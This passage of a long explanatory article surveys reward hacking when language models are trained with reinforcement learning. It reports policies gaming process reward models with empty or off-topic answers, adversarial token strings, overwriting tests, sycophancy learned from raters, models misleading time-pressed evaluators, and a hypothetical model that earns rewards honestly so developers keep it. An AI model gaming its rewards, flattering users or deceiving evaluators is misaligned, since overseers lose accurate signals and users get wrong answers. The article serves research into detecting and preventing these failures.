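In its discussion of key findings, the paper names two kinds of reward that DeepSeek considers robust against reward hacking: rules, and language models that compare an answer with a reference. The second kind is still a neural network judging correctness, and the policy could in principle learn which wrong answers it accepts. So in practice DeepSeek distinguishes judging with a reference answer from judging without one, and does not rule out every learned judge. It says the comparison works best for answers of a phrase or a sentence and generalizes poorly to long, open-ended ones. It publishes no test of how robust the comparison is under long training, which matters because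 DeepSeek and others later gave language-model verifiers a much larger role.

### Ai2's reasons in Tülu 3

Ai2, which gave RLVR its name, reached a similar arrangement by a different route and published more of the comparisons behind it. In *Tulu 3* (2024), it replaced the reward model with a function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It trained on 29,946 prompts, about three times Lambert's rounded figure. Half were mathematics questions and half instructions whose constraints a program can check.

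The researchers then trained policies on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, using either the verdict alone or the verdict plus the reward model's score, with six different strengths of the drift penalty. The verdict alone gave better results on GSM8K. Adding the scores made the results noisier, especially the average over all benchmarks, and they advise against using the scores.

Their complaint is about noise, not hacking, which makes sense for an arithmetic problem. If two answers both reach 20,100, a checker gives them the same reward, but the added reward-model score separates them by whatever raters tended to like. Part of the update then reinforces a difference unrelated to arithmetic, which hurts training even if the model never exploits the reward model.

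Computing time also influenced Ai2's choice of method, but in the preference stage, not in mathematics. Ai2 compared two ways of learning from preference pairs: RLHF with a reward model, using the PPO algorithm, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. Without much tuning, PPO performed as well as DPO or slightly worse. It took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one, a fourteenfold difference in machine time. Ai2 therefore used DPO for most of its preference experiments, which still trained the policy on raters' preferences.

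Tülu 3's RLVR stage also used a reward model, but only as the starting point for a value model. PPO, unlike the GRPO that DeepSeek used, needs this second network to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will get, and it uses the prediction as a baseline for judging the actual outcome. Ai2 tried starting the value model from the preference-trained policy and from a general reward model, and the reward model worked better, both on GSM8K and on the average of all benchmarks. The value model doesn't issue the reward, so a policy that wrongly raised its prediction would still get 0 for a wrong answer, though a poor baseline can make the updates less accurate. DeepSeek avoided value models because it considered them too computationally demanding to train alongside the policy and thought it infeasible to predict the final reward from a partial answer when the policy often goes back and revises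 its reasoning.

Ai2's experiments also show the pattern in DeepSeek's graph, but with no reward model issuing the score. When the researchers weakened the drift penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point, and its average over all benchmarks usually fell, in some runs by a lot. They call this overoptimization and report it for instructions with checkable constraints too. Some of the 8-billion-parameter policies reached 89.4% on GSM8K, above the 87.6% of the version that Ai2 released, but tended to do worse on other benchmarks. Training hard on a checker's results can therefore lower scores on other tasks, just as training on the helpfulness model was accompanied by lower Codeforces scores at DeepSeek. A falling score on a different task is weak evidence that a policy has exploited a reward model, because scores also fall when there isn't one.

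## How strong is the evidence that models exploit learned reward models and raters?

To show that a policy exploited a reward model, researchers need a second, more trustworthy score for the same answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes an experiment that provides one. DeepSeek relied on this paper for its claim about process reward models, although the experiment didn't use any.

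### Training against a copy of a known reward

Human labels at every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called this model "gold" and treated its scores as the truth. For each pair of answers to a prompt, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept another 10,000 for testing. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy, with no penalty for drifting from the initial policy, and tracked the gold score, which was not used to train the policy.

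The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, and the stretch after the peak is what researchers call overoptimization. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the policy's drift from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence:

KL = average of log( p(answer) / p_start(answer) ).

The average runs over answers from the trained policy. It is zero for a policy that hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy gives answers that used to be rare. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning followed

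R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets how fast the policy improves early on, and β sets how quickly drift reduces that improvement. The curve peaks where its slope, α − β − β log d, is zero, which is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain there is β times that distance. The gain falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the start as the peak.

Larger proxies had nearly the same α but a smaller β. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at d = 2.7 with a gain of 1.36. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to d = 4.5 and raises the gain to 1.79. A larger reward model therefore allows more training and a better result, but the gold score still eventually falls. More comparisons also helped once there were about 2,000. With fewer, the proxies predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less because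 it started out better, and its gold score peaked at almost the same drift.

This is good evidence that long optimization finds bad answers with high scores, because the researchers could measure the shortfall directly. The experiment has limits, some of which they list. They tested only two policy sizes and fit the formula to curves from one set of instruction-following prompts. The gold model is also right by definition, so the experiment measures reward-model error but not rater error.

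### What later work added

Removing the learned reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization if training still uses preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies this in methods such as DPO, which Ai2 used for Tülu 3. When GPT-4's verdicts replaced the gold score, the same formula fitted the results with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but did not eliminate the overoptimization.

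Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data changes the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a drift budget of K, the attainable gain grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) ).

The proof of the log M part assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so under this assumption a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. The expected best of n draws from a bell curve grows only as the square root of log n. The assumption is unrealistic, since the ability to generalize is what makes reward models useful.

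The experiments fit the rule anyway. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and fitted proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. Under the rule, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the attainable gain by only about 1.4. The safe drift budget grows with log M, so doubling it requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

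Aouad and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning. They selected the best of up to 8,192 sampled answers, or reweighted the samples, and used no human labels. If their result also holds for reinforcement learning, it is a better reason than any DeepSeek published for keeping a frozen reward model out of a run as long as R1-Zero's.

### Do raters reward agreement?

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic studied human preference data that the company had collected for training. They had a language model describe how the two answers in each pair differed, for example in truthfulness, confidence and agreement with the user's stated beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the rater chose. Agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, so the raters weren't simply rewarding flattery.

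In another test, the researchers had raters and a reward model choose between correct answers and well-written answers that agreed with a user's misconception. Both sometimes chose the sycophantic answer. This supports the premise that a reward model scores an answer by how closely it resembles answers that raters liked, including those they liked by mistake. The evidence about training is more mixed. Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training by imitation had also contributed.

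In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become conspicuously flattering. The company later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Offline tests and a trial with a small share of users had given good results. Some expert testers had found the model's manner slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update.

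The episode matters because it happened in a real product, not in an experiment designed to produce the failure. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no run with the user ratings removed. OpenAI's account also complicates the idea that learned rewards are simply to blame. The main signal presumably included reward models trained on paid raters' judgments, and OpenAI says that signal had been suppressing flattery. The failure came from the mixture of signals, particularly the part based on users rating answers to their own questions.

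In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues made a stronger claim, that training on human feedback teaches models to mislead the people who evaluate them. They tested models on programming problems and questions about long stories. Training did not make the models better at these tasks, but human evaluators with limited time accepted the trained models' wrong answers more often, by 24.1% on the story questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary training, and other researchers often cite it that way.

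A group that wanted to build on the story experiment inspected its code and found a very unusual setup. The software cut each story to a few hundred tokens, so the policy usually lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded convincing. The policy already chose option B in 88.5% of cases before reinforcement learning, and afterward the policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

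The group then repeated one experiment with a newer model, giving the policy the full stories and the reward model the relevant text. This time accuracy rose with the reward. When they withheld the text again, as in the original experiment, accuracy was lower but did not fall as the reward rose. Missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result, and the change of model or prompting must have mattered too. The group did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment.

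Wen replied that developers with little computing power do shorten texts, and that withholding the story imitates raters who have no time to read it. That describes some raters fairly, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when raters can check an answer. The programming half is also weak evidence against learned rewards, because its reward came from the two easiest tests for each problem. If those models learned to mislead evaluators, they did so while training against an incomplete checker.

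### Process reward models as the training reward

For mathematics, the checker itself supplies the second score, so a researcher can train on a learned reward and compare it with the verdicts the checker would have given. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, did this with a process reward model, multiplying its step scores to get one reward for the whole answer. Their table of results gives these accuracies, in per cent, on three sets of mathematics questions:

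| Training reward | Policy size | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 1.5 billion | 71.11 | 39.80 | 15.10 |
| Process reward model | 1.5 billion | 31.16 | 14.20 | 3.61 |
| Checker, with the process model only where every answer fails | 1.5 billion | 71.00 | 39.60 | 25.30 |
| Checker | 7 billion | 92.33 | 61.67 | 42.17 |
| Process reward model | 7 billion | 92.00 | 61.00 | 40.96 |

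The GSM8K scores of 71.11 and 31.16 belong to two separately trained policies, although Gupta and Joshi list them with an arrow that makes the result look like a collapse during training. The comparison leaves out the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much of the gap is damage and how much is missed improvement. At 7 billion parameters the gap almost disappears. That may be because the larger policy was better, but Agrawal and colleagues also trained it with LoRA, which adjusts a small add-on instead of all the parameters and may have limited the drift. Neither size had a penalty on drift.

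Another of their experiments favored the learned reward. They collected 2,969 questions on which every sampled answer still failed after a first round of training, and trained new 1.5-billion-parameter policies on these alone. The checker had almost nothing to reward on these questions, and the policy trained with it reached only 49.43% on GSM8K, while the policy trained with the flawed process reward model reached 64.52%.

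A second process reward model, which had taken no part in the training, also scored the answers. Answers from the policy trained on the first model averaged 0.51 under that model but only 0.03 under the second. Answers from the policy trained mostly on the checker averaged 0.20 and 0.14. The first policy's sharp drop points to reward-model error, though both reward models were neural networks and no person graded the answers.

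In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, with a process reward model from the Skywork family as the only reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To test how much of the reward depended on wording, they had solutions to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it, and 0.472 after rephrasing, so 43% of the gain from training (0.169 of 0.395) depended on wording alone.

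The other 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning, since the answers were still nearly all wrong. The problems were also far too hard for this policy, so it had few honest ways to earn a reward. Easier problems might have given a less dramatic result.

When the policy was trained with a different process reward model, from the Qwen family, its reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and its accuracy fell to zero. Every answer had become one sentence saying that the problem would be solved step by step. This reward model checks for the first wrong step, and a sentence without any mathematics contains none. Before the training runs, Tiwari and colleagues had searched for token strings that raise both models' scores for flawed solutions. With 100 tokens, the search raised the Skywork model's score from 0.237 to 0.954. It failed on the Qwen model, but that resistance did not protect the model from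 being exploited during ordinary reinforcement learning.

Other groups report similar shortcuts. In one experiment from *ScalePRM* (2025), policies attempted the question, failed, and then appended a different problem that was already solved. Two kinds of process reward model gave these answers full marks within 50 to 100 training steps. A model that judged only the finished answer worked until about step 400 and then collapsed too. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes policies that wrote their whole solution as a single step, and others that replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." to a mathematics question. These cases show that policies can quickly find such answers on their own. Most come from small models and from rewards that developers would now consider badly designed, so they are weak evidence of how often a careful setup fails.

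### A checker against a checker with a learned verifier

Process reward models have no reference answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested a milder arrangement, in which a language model compares the policy's answer with the reference. They added the model because checkers, though almost always right when they accepted an answer, rejected about 14% of correct ones. The model reviewed only answers that the checker had rejected, so it could add passes but never remove them.

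Gupta and Joshi trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy in several ways and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. The policy reached 55.0% with the checker alone and 57.3% when they added an off-the-shelf language-model verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the verifier on labelled examples. On a fixed set of answers, the fine-tuned verifier found 62% of the correct answers that the checker had missed, up from 49%, and a smaller share of the answers it accepted were wrong. But the policy trained with it reached only 55.6%, because the policy learned to trigger the verifier's errors. They estimate that the training reward diverged from the true reward near step 450.

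The "true" reward in this comparison is GPT-4o's verdict. Huang and colleagues checked GPT-4o against people on 1,000 examples and found very close agreement, but those were ordinary answers. If GPT-4o also wrongly accepted some of the exploiting answers, the real gap was larger than the measured one. The 55.6% also comes from the run's best checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), so it mostly reflects the policy before exploitation degraded it.

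Learned verifiers don't always fail in this way. Huang and colleagues saw no reward hacking with one that gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Verifiers that write out their reasoning were easy to fool with empty characters or garbled text, whether or not they had been fine-tuned. So the choice between a program and a neural network doesn't by itself determine whether a model can exploit the verifier, and accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to which networks will resist exploitation.

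### What the usual defences achieve

Developers who train against reward models know about these failures and have ways of managing them. The counterargument to using checkers is that these methods are enough.

**Stopping early** works if someone can tell when true performance peaks. Gao and colleagues could see this from the gold score, and Huang and colleagues could choose their best checkpoint by testing accuracy. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a gentler version for a model that edits video. When a process judge supplied a fixed share of the reward, the outcome reward fell after update 30, and 44.1% of attempts ran out of room before delivering a result, against 0.3% without the judge. When the researchers reduced the judge's share to zero between updates 20 and 30, three of the four kinds of task matched training on outcomes alone (0.568 against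 0.559), and the fourth improved more than it did without the judge. Creative writing has no outcome score to show when to stop, and DeepSeek faced this problem when it limited preference rewards to the last 400 steps.

Gao and colleagues found that penalizing drift did no better than stopping early in their runs. The penalty made the policy settle sooner, at a point on the same curve of gold score against drift. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

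**Ensembles** use several reward models and give the policy the lowest score, or a score reduced where the models disagree. In a 2023 copy of Gao's setup, Thomas Coste and colleagues found that ensembles nearly eliminated overoptimization when they only picked the best of many samples, and reduced it under reinforcement learning. Adding a small drift penalty to the ensembles during reinforcement learning prevented overoptimization without hurting performance. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found the same year that ensembles help but don't eliminate reward hacking, because their models often make the same mistakes. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining process reward models with different weaknesses, but they haven't tested it.

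**Retraining the reward model** on the policy's newest answers looks best on paper. If developers divide a run into k equal parts and retrain before each one, Gao and colleagues' formula becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The peak then lies k times as far out and is k times as high, as if each new reward model gave the policy a fresh start. Unlimited retraining would then give unlimited improvement, which can't be right, and the researchers say the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds. They didn't run the experiment. Cui and colleagues' short PRIME run gives the idea some support.

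**A gate** (third row of the table above) uses the checker's result whenever the checker can distinguish between the answers. With the gate, the small policy recovered from 31.16% to 71.00% on GSM8K and did better than with the checker alone on AMC. This was the largest recovery on a reasoning task among these defences, but a gate works only where a checker exists.

Retraining and ensembles don't remove rater error, and stopping early or limiting drift only reduces how much of it the policy learns. OpenAI responded to GPT-4o's flattery by restoring the previous version and promising to test for sycophancy before future releases.

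## Which kinds of Goodhart failure does a fixed checker remove, and which does it leave?

The failures of reward models are examples of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law applies to both a checker's verdict and a reward model's score, since both are measures used as targets, but the two don't fail in all the same ways.

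*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its link to the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues used the same four to interpret their overoptimization curves, so we can compare a reward model with a checker on each one.

### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, the highest-scoring answers tend to be good ones whose scores were also raised by the error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate probably isn't the best player.

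Suppose that the goal and the error both follow bell curves centred on zero. Then

expected goal = proxy score × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, an answer with a score of 4 is worth 2 on average. Training then delivers less than the reward suggests, but a higher score still means a better answer. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that this kind of noise could not by itself explain why their gold score eventually fell. On their analysis, retraining the reward model doesn't reduce the regressional part either.

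A checker that returns only 0 or 1 reduces regressional Goodhart, because luck cannot push one answer's score far above the rest. Some remains because the checker's verdicts can still occasionally be wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional Goodhart unavoidable for any inexact measure.

The size of the largest errors matters too. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when over-optimizing a measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, and that rare but very large errors favour harm. A reward model can output any number, so its errors have no upper limit, whereas a checker that returns 0 or 1 can misjudge correctness by at most 1. Despite this limit, a checker can still make a policy worse, as the worked case below shows.

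Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization moves answers out of the region where the proxy tracked the goal. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that overrates long answers. In other experiments, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. They expected extremal Goodhart to be the main reason their gold score fell.

An answer matcher has no training data for the policy to move away from. This is the best argument for checkers, because Gao and colleagues thought that such movement was the main cause of overoptimization.

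A hand-written rule can still be accurate in one range and wrong in another. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was built for. The mathematics checker had a similar flaw, accepting off-by-one answers when the reference answer was 10,000 or more. But the training set fixes the reference answers, so the policy can't steer towards the faulty range, and the error affects only questions with large answers.

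Test suites are more exposed to Goodhart failure. Their inputs are chosen to catch the mistakes programmers usually make, so passing is good evidence that a program works when it is a real attempt at the problem. If the policy starts writing programs that only list stored outputs, the tests are no longer informative. Gupta and Joshi still treat the claim that reference-based checkers lose accuracy during training as a hypothesis. The main evidence for it comes from a verifier that had no reference answers and was measured outside reinforcement learning.

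### Shortcuts and tampering

Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but padding an uninformative answer doesn't improve it. A reward model that has learned to score length still rewards the padding. The same can happen with a confident tone, a tidy layout or agreement with the user. An answer matcher ignores all of these, which removes style-dependent errors from the reward.

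Fixed checkers are still open to causal Goodhart failure. Sound reasoning usually leads to the right number, but training can make right numbers more common without improving the reasoning.

In the extreme case, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, someone sets the measure directly, as when a teacher changes students' grades. A policy that can edit files may be able to do this by overwriting the tests.

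Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story in which the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, a policy trained with a reward model may produce text designed to manipulate the network. A checker has no network to manipulate, but the tests, files and tools around it are ordinary software, and a capable policy may interfere with them.

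Manheim and Garrabrant also describe an agent that already has goals different from the regulator's and acts knowing how the regulator will select. In training, that would be a model that earns its rewards honestly so that the developers keep it. A perfect checker could not prevent this, because the model would give correct answers. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

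| Kind of failure | With a reward model | With a fixed checker |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Noise in the scores lifts some mediocre answers | Smaller; occasional wrong verdicts remain |
| Extremal | Scores become inaccurate for answers unlike those in the comparisons | Gone for a sound answer matcher; remains for test suites with gaps |
| Causal | Length, confidence and agreement raise the score without raising quality | Style earns nothing; a right result by a wrong route earns full reward |
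| Adversarial | The policy manipulates the network | No network to manipulate; tests, files and tools remain open to tampering |

### The property checked and the property wanted

Apart from occasional wrong verdicts and tampering, the entries that remain in the right-hand column arise because a checker tests one property, such as a matching number, while the developers want another, such as sound reasoning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression, meaning that the reward gives many different behaviours the same score.

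A model could answer a question asking for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 200 in four ways. The first answer groups the numbers into 100 pairs that each add up to 201. The second recalls the result from web text and invents a derivation for it. The third makes two mistakes that cancel, and the fourth is a lucky guess. All four put 20,100 in the box and score 1, so the reward doesn't favour the pairing method over the invented derivation.

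That matters only if the developers want more than the number, such as a method that works on new questions or reasoning that people can follow. Wang and colleagues expect more capable policies to exploit such blind spots more. Their survey proposes this as a hypothesis to tie together findings from many studies, so it explains the pattern better than it predicts how often a given checker will fail.

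For code, researchers can measure part of the gap by writing more tests. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding the tests in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, 80-fold lowered measured success rates by up to 28.9%. Extra tests narrow the gap but can't close it, since most programs accept far more inputs than anyone can run.

### Formal proof as the limiting case

Formal proof comes closest to closing the gap. In Lean, the problem's author states the claim in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from earlier ones. The result doesn't depend on the proof's style or on how familiar the kind of answer is. Because the kernel checks each step, a proof with two mistakes that cancel out no longer passes. Srivastava and Aggarwal wrote that a model cannot trick a formal proof checker, which is true of the kernel.

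But the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. It can't determine whether that statement expresses the problem its author intended. Suppose someone wants a proof that every whole number above 5 has a certain property, but mistakenly writes "every whole number above 5 and below 3". No such number exists, so the statement is true whatever the property is, and a valid proof of one or two lines will pass without solving the original problem.

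Such slips are not rare. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings. The auditors had mechanically proved 398 of them. Some statements were vacuous, like the one above. Others were impossible to prove, which unfairly lowers a model's score. The audit also found loopholes in the harness, the ordinary software that passes proofs to the kernel and records the results, so a sound kernel doesn't rule out interference with the check.

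The gap can widen when software also writes the formal statements. Gupta and Joshi mention a pipeline that automatically translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about one in six accepted answers was wrong. If developers fix the statements in advance, the policy can exploit only mistakes already in them. If the policy can influence the translation, it might learn to produce statements that are easy to prove.

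### What makes a proxy hackable

Developers have called exact matching "unhackable", and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give that word a precise meaning. They compare whole policies, not single answers. Let J_proxy(π) be the average proxy reward that a policy π earns, and J_true(π) the average of the reward the designers really care about. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

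J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then looks like progress and is in fact a loss. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2.

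A proxy reward that leaves something out can therefore be safe when each policy is a fixed plan. But a language model samples its answers, and training can shift their probabilities by any small amount. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the available policies include all such small variations, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same reward or rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

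Training against a fixed checker can lower the true value of a policy's answers even if the checker never scores a worse answer above a better one, because it can give unequal answers the same score. Suppose the designers value a correct answer with sound reasoning at 1, a correct answer with unsound reasoning at 0.5 and a wrong answer at 0, while the checker gives 1, 1 and 0. A policy that reasons soundly and is right 80% of the time averages 0.8 on both scales. A policy that is always right through unsound reasoning averages 1 from the checker but has a true value of 0.5. Training that moves from the first policy to the second raises the reward and lowers the true value.

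Under this definition, an exact-match check is unhackable only if matching is all the developers care about. Cui and colleagues' use of "unhackable" is therefore correct only for the final number.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition "clearly too restrictive". It argues that a useful definition should first settle what makes a proxy reasonable, then set a level of true reward below which a result counts as hacking. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Some of the policies that make a proxy hackable are harmless because training would never find them. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, even though the dishwashing reward would undervalue that achievement. Their proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions,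 and it shows limits on what a proxy can guarantee, not which policies training will reach.

### Rising reward, falling correctness

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study how a policy changes during training. They assume a fixed verifier that returns 0 or 1 and accepts every correct answer. They also assume gradient flow, an idealized form of training in which the policy's parameters move smoothly in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, so the average reward never falls.

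Two numbers describe the policy at any moment. The acceptance p is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, which is also the average reward. The hacked share q is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. Moya and colleagues call every accepted wrong answer a hack, including those the policy produces by accident. The probability of a correct answer is then

correctness = p(1 − q).

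In a hypothetical training run, the verifier at first accepts 40 of every 100 answers (p = 0.40), and 2 of those 40 are wrong (q = 0.05), which leaves 38 correct. Later it accepts 60 (p = 0.60), and 30 of those are wrong (q = 0.50), which leaves 30 correct. The average reward has risen from 0.40 to 0.60 while correctness has fallen from 0.38 to 0.30, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the run was succeeding.

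The general condition for this compares two rates. Correctness is falling whenever

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers. In the example, p rises by 0.20 and q by 0.45. If both rose steadily, the loss at the start would be 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18 and the gain 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, so correctness would improve slightly. By the end, the loss would be 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27 and the gain only 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10. A test of true accuracy at the very start of the run would therefore have missed the later decline.

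The hacked share can grow for two reasons, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias and leakage. Hack bias arises because hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so once they are common, they help increase their own share. Leakage occurs when the change that makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones also changes how likely hacks are relative to correct answers, which can either raise or lower the hacked share.

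They work out an example with one question and three possible answers: one correct, one hack and one that the verifier rejects. Each answer has its own adjustable parameter. In this setup, the hacked share grows only if the hack is already more probable than the correct answer. With the starting values above, the hack has a probability of 0.02 and the correct answer 0.38, so the hacked share would shrink. The rise to 0.50 requires a policy whose answers share parameters, as a language model's do. A trick that works on every question could plausibly produce that rise, since every question would reinforce the same trick while the correct answers differ from one question to the next.

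Their experiments with simple one-choice problems also show that the outcome depends on the initial share of hacks among accepted answers. When that share was 10%, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

Real training departs from the assumptions because updates use finite steps and limited samples, and developers sometimes add tests during a run. Mathematics checkers also reject some correct answers, and p(1 − q) then counts only the correct answers they accept.

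### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that logs alone are not enough to detect hacking, even if they contain every question, answer, verdict and parameter update. Two worlds could have the same verifier, with every accepted answer correct in one and some accepted answers wrong in the other. If the same policy starts in both worlds and gets the same random draws, it samples the same answers, receives the same verdicts and makes the same updates, so the logs are identical. An alarm computed from the logs therefore goes off in both worlds or in neither, and is wrong in one of them.

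Knowing that some accepted answers are hacks doesn't help to find them. Two worlds can have identical records even if every accepted answer that is correct in one is a hack in the other, and vice versa. Any method that labels a particular accepted answer from the record alone therefore has at least a 50% chance of error in one of the two worlds.

Moya and colleagues ask for an adjustment to training that makes hacks less probable without making correct answers less probable. The same swap shows that no adjustment is guaranteed to do this. An adjustment that makes hacks less probable in one world makes correct answers less probable in the other, and we can't tell from the record which world is the real one.

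Some defences, including the penalty on drift, limit the damage from hacks without favouring correct answers over them. If K is the average KL divergence from the starting policy, the probability of a hack can move from its starting value by at most √(K/2). When K is 0.02, that is a change of at most 0.10. If hacks were already common in the starting policy, staying close to it keeps them common.

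The proofs rely only on the verdicts being the sole feedback about correctness. They would also hold for a language-model verifier with frozen parameters and yes-or-no verdicts, so they give no reason to prefer reward models to checkers.

The impossibility result rules out only a guarantee that covers every assignment of correct and incorrect labels the verdicts allow, including bizarre ones. A programmer who reads an accepted program and finds just a list of stored outputs can tell that it is a hack, because the programmer knows what the task requires. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge can distinguish the two worlds when the verdicts can't. Their result shows that a monitor needs information from outside the checker to detect hacks.

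### Audits and their price

Moya and colleagues use audits, each of which reveals whether one accepted answer is really correct, and push the policy away from the hacks the audits find. This alone could also make correct answers rarer, because hacks and correct answers share parameters. They therefore remove the part of the push that would change how fast the total probability of accepted answers grows, so any probability the push takes from hacks goes to correct answers.

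The guarantee requires audits to cover every hack the policy might produce, and the push to stay strong enough throughout training to outweigh the verifier's pull towards hacks. Partial audits can work if the hacks they find point in roughly the same direction as those they miss.

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier digits wrong, so copying the hint always earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct.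 With the correction, 97.2% were correct when audits covered every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they covered a quarter of them.

The result for ordinary GRPO shows how misleading a training reward can be, but not how often this happens, because the researchers put the hack in the prompt and taught it to the model beforehand. The result for partial audits is more useful, because the correction is worthwhile only when a developer can't audit every accepted answer. A developer who could do so could use the audit itself as the reward.

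Audits must also use information that the checker lacks. For a digit puzzle, a stricter program is enough. For reasoning or software, the auditor would often have to be a person or another language model, whose mistakes would then enter training, and Moya and colleagues warn that inaccurate labels can weaken the correction. To remove the hacks that a checker leaves, developers may therefore have to bring back the kind of judge it replaced.

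## What happens when the reference answer or the checker is wrong by accident?

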